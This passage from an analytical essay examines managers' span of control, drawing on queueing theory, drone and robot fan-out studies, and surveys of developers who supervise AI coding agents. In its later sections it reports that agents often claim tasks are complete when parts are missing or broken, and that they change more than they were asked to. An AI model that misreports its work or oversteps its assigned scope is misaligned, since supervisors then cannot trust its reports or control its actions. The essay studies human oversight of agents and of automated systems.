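There may be good reasons to keep units small. Anderson reports Dunbar's view that more friendships form in units smaller than 150 and that the sense of common purpose weakens above that. He also warns that in large organisations departments can become rivals and employees reluctant to keep management informed. These effects are plausible, but they could set in gradually as units grow. Some companies have also moved well past such caps. Wooldridge notes that W. L. Gore, a manufacturer, once limited its plants to 150 people, but they now average closer to 250. The Mars family capped the headquarters of its confectionery company at 50 people,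 and the company raised this to 100 after it bought the chewing-gum maker Wrigley in 2008. Both companies evidently could function above their old limits, though they might have been better off keeping them.

### Relationships take time

Dunbar's research does support one claim that matters to supervisors, that relationships need regular time. Li and colleagues' figures show that each of a person's closest five people gets nearly 12% of that person's social energy, and each of the outer 135 gets about an eighth of one per cent. In the Steelcase interview, Dunbar estimates that someone in the outer circle gets about 20 seconds a day, or two hours a year. A direct report who meets the manager for half an hour a week gets more than twenty hours a year, so a direct report who isn't close to the manager can still take up much more of the manager's time than an ordinary friend does.

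A manager who takes on more direct reports without spending more total hours with them has less time for each relationship. Researchers commonly expect this to matter. *Leader Psychological Need Satisfaction Trickles Down* (2022), for instance, adjusted for span of control because a large span might make it harder to develop good relationships with all employees. This is a sensible expectation, though the paper gave it as a reason for the adjustment, not as a finding. It doesn't imply a particular limit, since going from 14 direct reports to 15 reduces each person's time with the manager by about 7%, and going from 15 to 16 reduces it by about 6%.

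Notes help a manager less with relationships than with memory. MacKay imagines a manager who reads an AI-generated summary just before meeting with Taylor, a direct report, and learns that Taylor had a hard few weeks, prefers directness and hopes for a promotion. He compares this to knowing an actor from a page on a film website. Taylor may not trust the manager any more than before, and the manager may not notice when Taylor is quiet because something is wrong. Building trust takes hours together, and a manager can find that time by having fewer direct reports or by giving up other work.

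## What sets a supervisor's load: time, interruptions and checking

A manager who has 20 hours a week for supervision and spends 2.5 of them on each direct report can have eight direct reports. If each one needs only an hour, the same manager can have twenty. In general,

span of control = hours available for supervision ÷ hours each direct report needs

This is Hamilton's argument about the ten-hour day, written as a division. It gives numbers close to the traditional span limits without any claim about memory or relationships.

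### The time budget

Twenty hours a week is a realistic figure for the time a manager has to supervise. Harter's *Span of Control: What's the Optimal Team Size for Managers?*, an analysis for the polling company Gallup, reports that 97% of US managers also have work of their own, such as serving customers, which takes up a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours. Four hours of meetings with the manager's own boss and colleagues would reduce it to 20.

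The 2.5 hours might consist of a half-hour meeting, an hour of checking the subordinate's work, and an hour of questions and decisions. A supervisor with 20 hours available can supervise five to nine people, which is Miller's range, if each person needs between about 2 hours 15 minutes and 4 hours. Many jobs probably need that much supervision, so it isn't surprising that experienced managers settled on similar numbers.

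Unlike a memory limit, the time budget changes with the job. A manager who gives up all work of her own has 36 hours a week for supervision instead of 20, enough for fourteen people at 2.5 hours each. A new recruit who needs five hours a week takes as much time as two of them. Gallup's figures fit this loosely. Nearly half of the managers who spend more than 40% of their time on their own work have fewer than five direct reports, compared with 37% of all managers. But the small team may be the cause, since it leaves a manager more time for other work.

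Subordinates whose work interlocks need more of a manager's time, because the manager also has to settle matters between them. Suppose a manager has 20 hours a week for supervision, each subordinate needs one hour, and each pair whose work interlocks needs another half hour. The manager could supervise twenty people who work independently. If everyone's work interlocks, seven people form 21 pairs and take 7 + 10.5 = 17.5 hours, while eight form 28 pairs and take 8 + 14 = 22 hours, so the limit is seven. The half hour is invented, but the example shows that a limit of exactly seven can result from time constraints alone.

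### Waiting for a supervisor who isn't fully busy

The time budget is too optimistic because it assumes that the manager can use all of the 20 hours. Suppose each subordinate needs an hour a week, split into six ten-minute questions. If the questions came exactly ten minutes apart, a manager with twenty subordinates could answer them all and nobody would wait. In practice three people have questions at once, and then nobody has one for half an hour. The manager can't answer questions before they are asked, so the quiet half hour is lost for supervision.

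Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait. If questions arrive independently at random, and many are short and a few are long, then

average wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time a question takes and ρ is the fraction of the supervision time that the manager spends answering. Each subordinate in the example adds 5% to ρ.

| Direct reports | How busy the manager is | Average wait before a ten-minute question gets attention |
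|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 14 | 70% | 23 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 40 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | grows without limit |

These waits are measured in supervision hours, so they are longer by the clock. The nineteenth subordinate adds as much work as the eleventh did, but doubles everybody's wait. The waits would be half as long if every question took exactly ten minutes, and in a small team they are shorter than these figures because someone who is already waiting doesn't usually ask a second question. But waits always rise steeply as the manager gets close to fully busy, so a sensible span is well below the one that fills the time budget.

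Researchers who study drone and missile operators have a rule of thumb that an operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above that level. For managers this is only a rough guide, since a late answer in an office rarely leads to anything as serious as the loss of an aircraft. Applied to the examples here, it would cut a span of twenty to fourteen, and a span of eight to five or six.

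### What interruptions cost

A manager can shorten the waits by letting people interrupt, but this takes more of the manager's time. Suppose twelve subordinates each ask two questions a day, and each question takes five minutes. The questions take two hours in total, or four if the manager needs another five minutes each time to get back into the interrupted work. Saving them for a daily meeting would avoid most of the extra time, but someone who gets stuck at ten in the morning might then wait until four.

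Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, found evidence by accident that messages can distract supervisors from urgent work. She had 42 Navy participants supervise simulated Tomahawk missiles, and their main job was to redirect the missiles in flight when the situation changed. They also received questions in a chat window, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. She told them repeatedly that the chat was their least important task, but many answered every question before turning to an urgent redirection.

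Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after a notice to redirect a missile. They had lower overall scores, which combined decision speed and accuracy. The correlation was −0.29, so chattiness accounts for only 8% or 9% of the variation in scores. She calls the analysis exploratory because she hadn't planned it. People who get absorbed in chat may also be weaker operators for other reasons.

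The timing and content of interruptions matter as well as their number. According to research that Cummings cites, messages disrupt people less when they concern the current task or arrive between tasks. Interruptions can also cause errors as well as take time. In 1987 an air traffic controller contacted a Northwest Airlines crew who were partway through a checklist. The crew forgot to finish it and tried to take off with the flaps set wrongly, and 154 people died.

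The time people take to resume a task is hard to measure. Software can record when an operator clicks on a drone, but not when he remembers what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell gave this as their reason for not separating the time operators spent reorienting themselves from the time they spent solving the problem.

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers expressed the supervisor's time budget as a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep usefully at work at once. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it each time it needs attention.

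Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. A robot that works alone for 15 minutes and then needs three minutes of help takes 3 minutes out of every 18, or one sixth of the operator's time. So the operator can run six robots. Written out, with NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time,

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

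and 15/3 + 1 = 6. The "+ 1" is the robot that the operator is helping while the other five work.

A manager's time budget follows the same formula in different units. A subordinate who needs 2.5 hours of supervision in a 40-hour week has a neglect time of 37.5 hours, which gives a fan-out of 16. A manager who can supervise for only half the week has time for eight subordinates.

Olsen and Goodrich warn against maximising neglect time for its own sake. A robot that drives at half the speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer and run more robots, but the robots don't get anywhere faster. Similarly, a manager could supervise more people if each did less work. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only as statements in formal logic. Writing the orders might take longer than the extra autonomy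 saves. A manager who writes a ten-page brief so that a subordinate needn't ask questions faces the same trade-off. Olsen and Goodrich mention the operator's memory as a further constraint, but their formula doesn't include it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea of tolerance for neglect to work out what an operator can do in the time that a robot leaves free.

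Like the time budget, the formula ignores waiting. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time, WT, to the denominator:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits two minutes before the operator gets to it, fan-out falls from 6 to 15/(3 + 2) + 1 = 4.

Two minutes is about what chance alone would produce. Suppose the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, as the questions did in the earlier example. An operator with six robots would be busy 81% of the time, and each robot would wait more than four minutes whenever it needed help. On average, only four of the six would be working on their own. With four robots, the wait is just under two minutes and the operator is busy 60% of the time. With five, the operator is slightly over the 70% mark.

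The revised formula is better read as a penalty for letting robots stand idle than as a literal account of the operator's time. While one robot waits, the operator is usually working on another, so the wait takes none of the operator's time. Cummings and Mitchell meant the formula only as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone can control, not as an exact prediction.

### Fan-out in a maze

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the original formula with simulated robots that had to find ten targets in a maze. Each participant had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and told a robot where to go by dragging a marker across the screen. Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving. They switched to races among eight people in a room, with cash prizes, because some students in early trials took their payment without really trying.

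The robots were of three kinds. The simplest stopped when it hit an obstacle, another bounced off and carried on, and the most advanced planned a route around any obstacles within range of its sensors. The researchers also varied how much of the maze was blocked, and in one competition they lowered the screen resolution, so participants had to scroll.

| Robot | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% blocked | 35% blocked, with scrolling |
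|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off them | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans a route | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

Fan-out ranged from about one to nine, although the participants did the same task and presumably had a similar range of working-memory capacity each time. In the first competition, the planning robots stayed active 3.3 times as long between commands as the simplest ones, and their fan-out was 3.5 times as high, roughly as the formula predicts. If each robot took up one of four or seven memory slots, it is hard to see why a clearer maze would nearly double the number of planning robots that people kept moving.

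Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck. This gave figures that were much too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or gave the robot only short trips because they didn't trust it. Trust probably affects a manager's span in the same way, since checking a subordinate twice as often as necessary halves the subordinate's neglect time.

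Interaction time also grew with the number of robots. In another competition, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the bouncing robots, which changed how many robots each person could run. Participants kept an average of 4.4 robots moving at the slowest speed and 1.6 at the fastest. Olsen and Wood calculated that each intervention took about 39% more effort with the larger number of robots. They attribute the difference to monitoring more robots and recalling each one's situation when switching to it. The time budget therefore overestimates how many subordinates one person can supervise when spans are wide, because each subordinate needs more hours as the supervisor adds others.

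### Drones and missiles

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version of the formula on twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants watched them and changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Three people used each of four displays, which ranged from a table of text to a timeline that armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. With most displays, the participants gave the orders to arm and fire. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with thirteen.

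Drones waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out what to do, 35 seconds in a queue behind another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. Cummings and Mitchell counted this last kind of waiting only when the operator wasn't doing anything else. It made up 63% of all the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including the waits lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% for the most automated display and by up to 67% for the others.

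One of the displays showed busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each display, so the differences between displays are weak evidence. The finding that people fail to notice trouble is firmer because it held for all four displays.

Human subordinates can ask for help, so this kind of waiting is probably shorter for them. It will still happen when someone doesn't know his work has gone wrong or doesn't want to say so.

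Other experiments produced very different maximums. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, collected the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in each of several simulations. These are some of them:

| What the operator controlled | Who chose the route | Who made the mission decisions | Most vehicles |
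|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Computer, if the operator approved | Operator | 2 |
| Combat drones | Computer, if the operator approved | Operator, from the computer's suggestions | 5 |
| Search munitions | Computer | Computer, if the operator approved or didn't object | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Computer | Computer, if the operator approved | 12 |

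As the formula predicts, operators controlled more vehicles when the computer did more of the work. The researchers estimated the levels of automation afterwards, from studies that weren't designed to compare them, and in most of the studies experts judged whether performance was acceptable. So the table shows a trend but doesn't give reliable limits for each type of vehicle.

The best number of vehicles for one person to control is also lower than the most they can control. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a model of combat drones that accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays. Performance got much worse beyond about five drones, but the best number was between two and four. A manager who can just about cope with twelve subordinates might likewise get better results with eight.

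### How closely the supervisor checks

How many people or machines someone can supervise also depends on how closely they check them. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, researchers redesigned the form operators used to check drones and measured the time saved. With the original paper checklist, five experienced operators took five minutes to check each drone, or about 25 minutes for a round of five. They noticed most faults late, were exhausted within an hour and couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone. With the redesigned form's coloured fault indicators, a check took two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. After further improvements, they could supervise about 15 drones.

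Noticing a fault is easier than finding its cause. Operators took 13 minutes on average to find the cause until the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. The graphs cut this to under five minutes in nearly every case. But operators could then supervise only about ten drones, fewer than before, mainly because they spent more of their attention on finding causes.

Controlling drones' missions took far more attention than checking that the drones were working. Ten operators each used three drones to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up before the end. With better tools, single operators later managed three drones but not four.

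Sharing the work also had drawbacks. Three operators with one drone each missed 1% of the vehicles leaving a building, compared with 3% for one operator running all three drones with special tools. But the three operators reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8%, and took 13 minutes to settle into the task instead of three and a half. An organisation that narrows its spans has to do this kind of coordination as well as pay the extra salaries.

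A supervisor can also oversee more people or agents by checking less. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues distinguish management by consent, in which the computer acts only if the operator approves, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator objects in time. Management by exception takes less of the operator's time but makes it easier to let mistakes through. The US Army's Patriot air defence system used it in Iraq and gave operators about 15 seconds to object. The system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The short time limit, confusing and often wrong displays, and too little operator training all contributed.

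Requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee that the operator checks the proposal. In one experiment with combat drones, operators got used to accepting the computer's proposals, which were usually right, and as a result attacked more things that weren't targets. A fan-out figure doesn't show whether the operator was still checking anything by the end.

### How many people managers supervise

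If the brain limited managers to seven or nine direct reports, few would exceed that number for long. Gallup found that US managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. The 13% of managers with 25 or more direct reports raise the average, and the median is only five or six.

That median is within Miller's range of five to nine, but 37% of managers have fewer than five direct reports and about a third have ten or more. Large teams account for an even greater share of subordinates. If 100 managers had 1,210 direct reports between them, then on Gallup's figures the 66 managers with fewer than ten could have at most 409 of those people. At least about two-thirds of subordinates would therefore work for someone with ten or more direct reports.

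Chief executives' spans have also grown. *How Many Direct Reports?* (Neilson and Wulf, *Harvard Business Review*, 2012) used records from about 300 large American companies. The average chief executive had 4.7 direct reports in 1986–90, 5.3 in 1991–95, 6.5 in 1996–99 and 9.8 in 2004–08. The last figure is above the eight or nine that the president of General Electric thought too many in 1922. Working memory can't have doubled in twenty years, but the job changed. Fewer companies had a chief operating officer between the chief executive and everyone else, and specialists such as heads of marketing or technology began to report directly to the chief executive.

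Spans also change while one person holds the job. When Sara Mathew became chief executive of Dun & Bradstreet in 2010, she had sixteen direct reports, six inherited from her predecessor and ten from her previous post. After settling on a strategy, she cut the number to seven and expected it to rise to nine. Neilson and Wulf found this pattern typical: new chief executives keep a wide span while they learn the business, then narrow it, and end with about six as they prepare a successor. They recommend a smaller span for executives who spend more of their time on customers, regulators or committees, so their advice is also a rough time budget. They criticise executives who aim for seven because they once came across it as a rule, or who copy a successful colleague's span.

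The consulting firm McKinsey gave up on a single number. McKinsey's *How to identify the right ‘spans of control’ for your organization* recommends a range for each of five kinds of manager:

| Kind of manager | Example | Recommended span |
|---|---|---|
| Player/coach | Vice-president of a specialist function | 3–5 |
| Coach | Customer-analytics manager | 6–7 |
| Supervisor | Accounting manager | 8–10 |
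| Facilitator | Accounts payable manager | 11–15 |
| Coordinator | Call-centre manager | 15 or more |

These ranges come from the firm's experience redesigning its clients' organisations, not from an experiment. But the four factors it uses to sort managers fit easily into the time budget. The amount of work managers do themselves determines how many hours they have left for supervision. How standardised the subordinates' work is, how much it varies between them, and how much training it needs determine how many hours each subordinate takes.

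Spans above seven show that seven isn't a ceiling, but they don't show that wide spans are good, because companies have been removing managers to save money and can do that whether or not the remaining managers cope. *The megamanager era* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Meta set up an engineering division with 50 employees to each manager. Lichtenberg also cites a survey in which 75% of heads of human resources thought managers were already overwhelmed. He expects coaching of junior staff to suffer first, which would be easy to miss because the effects take years to appear.

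Gallup's data suggest that a manager's attention matters more than team size. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that their manager had given them meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. This is weak evidence that feedback causes engagement, because engaged employees may simply rate their managers more generously, and Gallup sells tools for selecting and training managers. Even if feedback does cause engagement, it takes time. Gallup thinks a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes a week with each person is enough, which takes three to six hours with twelve direct reports. With fifty, 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, so a manager with 20 hours a week for supervision would have nine minutes left per person for everything else.

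## Which demands remain when the subordinates are AI agents

Gallup recommends a weekly conversation with each employee because it keeps people engaged in their work. A supervisor of AI agents can skip it, since an agent doesn't lose interest. OPM's *General Schedule Supervisory Guide* (1998) helps to show what else the supervisor can skip. OPM, the US government's personnel office, uses the guide to grade supervisors' jobs, and it lists ten basic duties towards employees:

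| Duty towards employees | With AI agents |
|---|---|
| Plan the work and set priorities | Remains |
| Assign work to suit its difficulty and people's abilities | Remains, as a choice of model and settings |
| Evaluate performance | Checking the work remains, but the annual appraisal goes |
| Advise, counsel and instruct | Instruction remains, but counselling goes |
| Interview candidates and recommend promotions | Shrinks to choosing a product |
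| Hear and resolve complaints | Goes |
| Give warnings and reprimands | Goes, though the supervisor may have to change instructions or permissions |
| Identify training needs and arrange training | Mostly goes, though the supervisor still has to supply background information |
| Find ways to improve production | Remains |
| Develop performance standards | Remains |

OPM has a shorter list of duties for supervisors whose agency pays a contractor to do the work. These supervisors compare the cost of contracting with the cost of doing the work in-house, describe what they need, set deadlines and standards, track progress, and accept, reject or correct the result. All five duties apply to agents almost unchanged, so supervising agents is closer to buying work from a contractor than to managing staff. But a contractor supervises its own workers and can lose money over bad work, whereas the person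 who starts agents has to supervise them and bear the consequences of bad work.

### What drops out

Most of the demands that disappear are personal. An agent has no career to plan, doesn't need encouragement after a bad week, and won't resign because a colleague got the better project. A supervisor can give one agent all the interesting work, or stop another halfway through a task, without having to make it up to anyone.

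Replacing people with agents removes personal grudges but not all conflict, because two agents can edit the same file in incompatible ways. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who ran several coding agents at once. Most of them put considerable effort into dividing the work so that the agents didn't interfere with one another. Urwick's condition about interlocking work still matters, because someone has to settle the issues that arise between agents.

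The time a manager saves by supervising agents instead of people depends on how much supervision time went to personal matters. In the earlier time budget, the weekly meeting took half an hour of the 2.5 hours that each direct report needed. Without it, 20 hours of supervision cover ten subordinates instead of eight. Some of the meeting was probably about the work, so ten is an overestimate. A manager whose staff quarrel or need a lot of coaching would save more. However, an agent can work through the night and may produce far more work to check in a week than an employee does.

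One experiment suggests that leading agents and leading people take similar skills. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, had people lead AI agents in solving problems, and also assigned them repeatedly to lead random groups of humans. The participants' performance with agents correlated strongly (0.81) with their effect on the human groups. Good leaders of both asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversation. This is evidence that communication remains part of the job when the subordinates are agents. It is weaker evidence about motivation, loyalty and careers, which have little time to matter in a laboratory session.

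### What remains

Software developers were early to hand whole tasks to agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026. The results are self-reports from current users of coding agents, so they exclude developers who had stopped using them.

The developers had to keep specifying the work after the agent started. Their most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% said they stepped in because it was about to run a risky command.

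Agents also need to be given more background than people do, because employees pick up much of it by working somewhere. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an agent that a large technology company had added to the chats and shared documents of more than 20 teams. It quoted outdated notes as if they were current, turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. A new employee would probably stop doing such things after being corrected once. In Wu and colleagues' survey, one developer complained of spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions", and a quarter of the developers lost progress when an agent's context reset unexpectedly, which can mean explaining everything again.

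Supervisors of agents still have to answer questions. In fact, 57% of the developers wanted agents to stop and ask when instructions were ambiguous, but each question interrupts the supervisor. One developer running five or six agents told Long and colleagues that he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or trying to redirect it.

Checking the agents' work is probably the largest task left. In the survey, 41% of respondents often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 69% agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produced. Some employees exaggerate their progress too, but a manager can learn over the years which ones do. This may be harder with an agent whose maker keeps replacing the underlying model.

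The supervisor also cannot hand over responsibility. Half of the developers admitted they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for such code. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports similar feelings from workshops in which people checked an AI system's grading of exams. One participant wanted a person to answer for each grade, because "we can't say it is the AI". Another mainly checked exams that the AI had given full marks, which seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, and felt bad about taking marks away. They felt an obligation to the students, and would have felt it whether a person or an AI had done the grading.

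Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. Both can be true because someone can work fewer hours while spending more of them on understanding work they didn't do. A time budget may therefore overestimate how many agents a person can supervise, since the supervisor may tire before using all the budgeted hours.

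### What agents add

An employee who spends a day on a problem comes back with a result and perhaps a page of explanation. An agent produces a record of its reasoning, tool use, changes of plan and exchanges with other agents several times faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, may be practically impossible to answer from such a record. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

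An agent's supervisor also has several roles at once, as the person who wants the task finished, judges whether the result is right, and approves risky steps along the way. Companies often give these jobs to different people because someone who needs the result soon is tempted to approve things quickly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the overseer not be someone who benefits from the approval.

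Frequent requests for approval make this worse, because people stop paying attention to them. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewing code carefully evidently doesn't make people careful about approving actions. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, since many actions are familiar and low-risk.

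Better agents need help less often, so their supervisor spends long periods watching with little to do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. A machine that takes over the routine work also takes away the operator's practice and leaves only the hard cases. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the time drones spent waiting was due to problems the operator hadn't noticed. An experienced employee who works alone for months can also leave a manager out of practice, but the employee will usually say when something is wrong.

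Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research, and the evidence is uneven. Good evidence supports the claim that people skim, approve too easily and accept wrong suggestions. The evidence that they permanently lose skill by supervising agents is thinner, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for someone to authorise.

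The proposed remedies include regular breaks, practising the work without AI, planting known errors to see whether the supervisor catches them, and having supervisors write down their own view before seeing the agent's. These are reasonable, but they all take time. A supervisor who adopts them will check work better but be able to supervise fewer agents.

### Whether agents impose a social burden

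Agents mostly impose no social burden, as people who expect to supervise many of them usually assume, but some people do treat agents as social partners. Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 users of the agent that the technology company had added to its teams. One user's team gave it a name and female pronouns and talked about its "soul". Another user had never imagined that it would "try to be my friend" and disliked it.

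The agent also caused some awkwardness. When an engineering lead told it to stop talking in a team channel, it sent a private message asking the lead to raise such things in private. A colleague who saw the message concluded that the agent had feelings. The agent also suggested meetings that nobody had asked for or wanted, so people had to turn down their colleagues.

Users therefore spent some effort deciding how to treat the agent and what to let it do. Qadri and colleagues didn't measure this effort or compare it with the effort another human colleague would require. The agent's developers had also instructed it to be friendly and sociable, and a company that found this tiresome could change the instructions. Several remarks in the interviews suggest the burden is lighter than with people. One user said an agent "can't reject you". Another said people take time to explain things to a struggling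 junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful immediately.

Some people also become attached to AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or romance. Software can therefore matter to people socially, but those users were looking for a relationship, so their attachment isn't evidence that a developer with ten coding agents has to put effort into ten relationships.

No study seems to have measured the social cost of supervising agents at work. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments with other aims. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed an August 2024 trial with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. About half of them supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries. They took over chats when it failed and continued to handle other chats themselves.

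The workers kept up the quality of service when the agent handed over a problem it couldn't handle. They did less well when the system handed over a chat because the customer was already frustrated, sending fewer messages and doing less to find information and offer solutions. Pay doesn't explain the difference, since workers earned the same for both kinds of chat. So the emotional load came from customers, and removing human subordinates doesn't remove it. The trial didn't measure how the workers felt about the agent itself.

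The other experiment, run by a team led by Emma Wiles of Boston University according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, changed only who managers believed had written the documents they were reviewing. About 1,200 managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, and others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written them.

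Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report that managers found 18% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee was responsible. The managers also accepted less accountability themselves and assigned more to the AI. There was little sign of these effects in the large majority of organisations, which hadn't already put AI agents on their organisation charts. The experiment measured how well managers checked work, not their stress or time, so it isn't evidence of a social burden. But it suggests that treating an agent as a colleague can make supervision worse, and that a company can avoid this by calling the agent a tool.

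### One person and a hundred agents

If working with agents doesn't involve social relationships, Dunbar's number doesn't limit how many of them one person can direct. That is no reason to expect a span of a hundred, though, because Dunbar's number was never a reason for the traditional span of six to eight direct reports. *The Post-Managerial Era* (Shah, 2026) nonetheless attributes the traditional span to "cognitive limits (Dunbar's number, communication overhead)" and claims that with agents "the leverage ratio shifts to 1:100+".

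Shah's explanation is that agents communicate with one another asynchronously and at machine speed. This may well make the agents faster, but the supervisor doesn't read or decide any faster. Someone with 20 hours a week for supervision has 12 minutes a week for each of a hundred agents. By the fan-out formula, each agent would have to work alone for 99 times as long as the supervisor spends on each intervention. If an intervention takes five minutes, the agent must run for more than eight hours before the next one. Some agents can do that, but it is hard to check eight hours of work in five minutes.

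Shah wants more than 92% of agent runs to finish without human help. If exactly 92% do, and each of the hundred agents completes one run an hour, eight runs an hour need a person. If each of those takes ten minutes, the supervisor has 80 minutes of work every hour, even before checking the 92 runs that finished without help.

Shah describes a structure that could work better. Some agents divide a goal into tasks, others carry them out, and others check the results, while the person sets goals and deals with exceptions. But the person's span of control is then the handful of agents that report to them directly, and the hundred is the size of the organisation underneath. Like a department head with team leaders, the person relies on the middle layer to supervise well. Shah warns that this layer may fail if one agent treats another's false output as fact and passes it on.

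### How many agents can work together

How many agents can cooperate is a separate question from how many one person can supervise. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied groups of agents that had to agree on one of two options with no reason to prefer either. Each agent in turn saw what all the others had chosen and chose again.

The probability that an agent picked option A followed a simple formula for nearly all the models:

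P = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the number of agents who hold A minus the number who don't, divided by the size of the group, and β is how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. If 35 out of 50 agents hold A, m is (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4. An agent with a β of 1 picks A 69% of the time, and one with a β of 3 picks it 92% of the time.

A group of N agents agrees quickly if β is above about half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for fifty agents and 3.5 for a thousand. For most models β fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all of which are now out of date.

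De Marzo and colleagues compared these critical sizes with a human limit of about 200, which they took from Dunbar. But Dunbar's number counts the relationships one person maintains, not how many people can agree on something. The experiment also had no human supervisor, so a critical size of 1,000 doesn't mean someone can manage 1,000 agents.

In a more recent study, *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent received a small piece of a hidden flag, and the agents exchanged messages in pairs to work out which country the flag belonged to. Among GPT-4o agents, the share with the right answer was highest in groups of 16 and fell in larger groups.

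Their explanation is that agents see different evidence. France's flag is blue, white and red, and Peru's is red and white. An agent that sees some blue can rule out Peru, but one that sees only red and white may believe the flag is Peru's and keep telling the others so. In one run, four agents didn't have enough evidence, 16 agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

The chance that at least one of N agents has a particular kind of piece is 1 − (1 − a)^N, where a is the share of pieces of that kind. If 30% of pieces reveal the right country and 5% suggest the wrong one, a group of four has a 76% chance of holding at least one revealing piece and a 19% chance of holding at least one misleading piece. With 16 agents the chances are over 99% and 56%, and with 64 a misleading piece is nearly certain too. The best group size depends on these shares, so 16 is not the best size in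 general.

Other changes to the game mattered too. When every agent could see all the others' answers, better instructions on how to use them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. Teams that mixed two models did better than teams using only one of them. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against treating their results as conclusions about agents in real use. *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), NTT Research's press release about the experiment, still presents them as advice on organising a company's agents, but says that the effect depends on the task. No person supervised the agents, and the "manager" in some versions of the game was another AI model.

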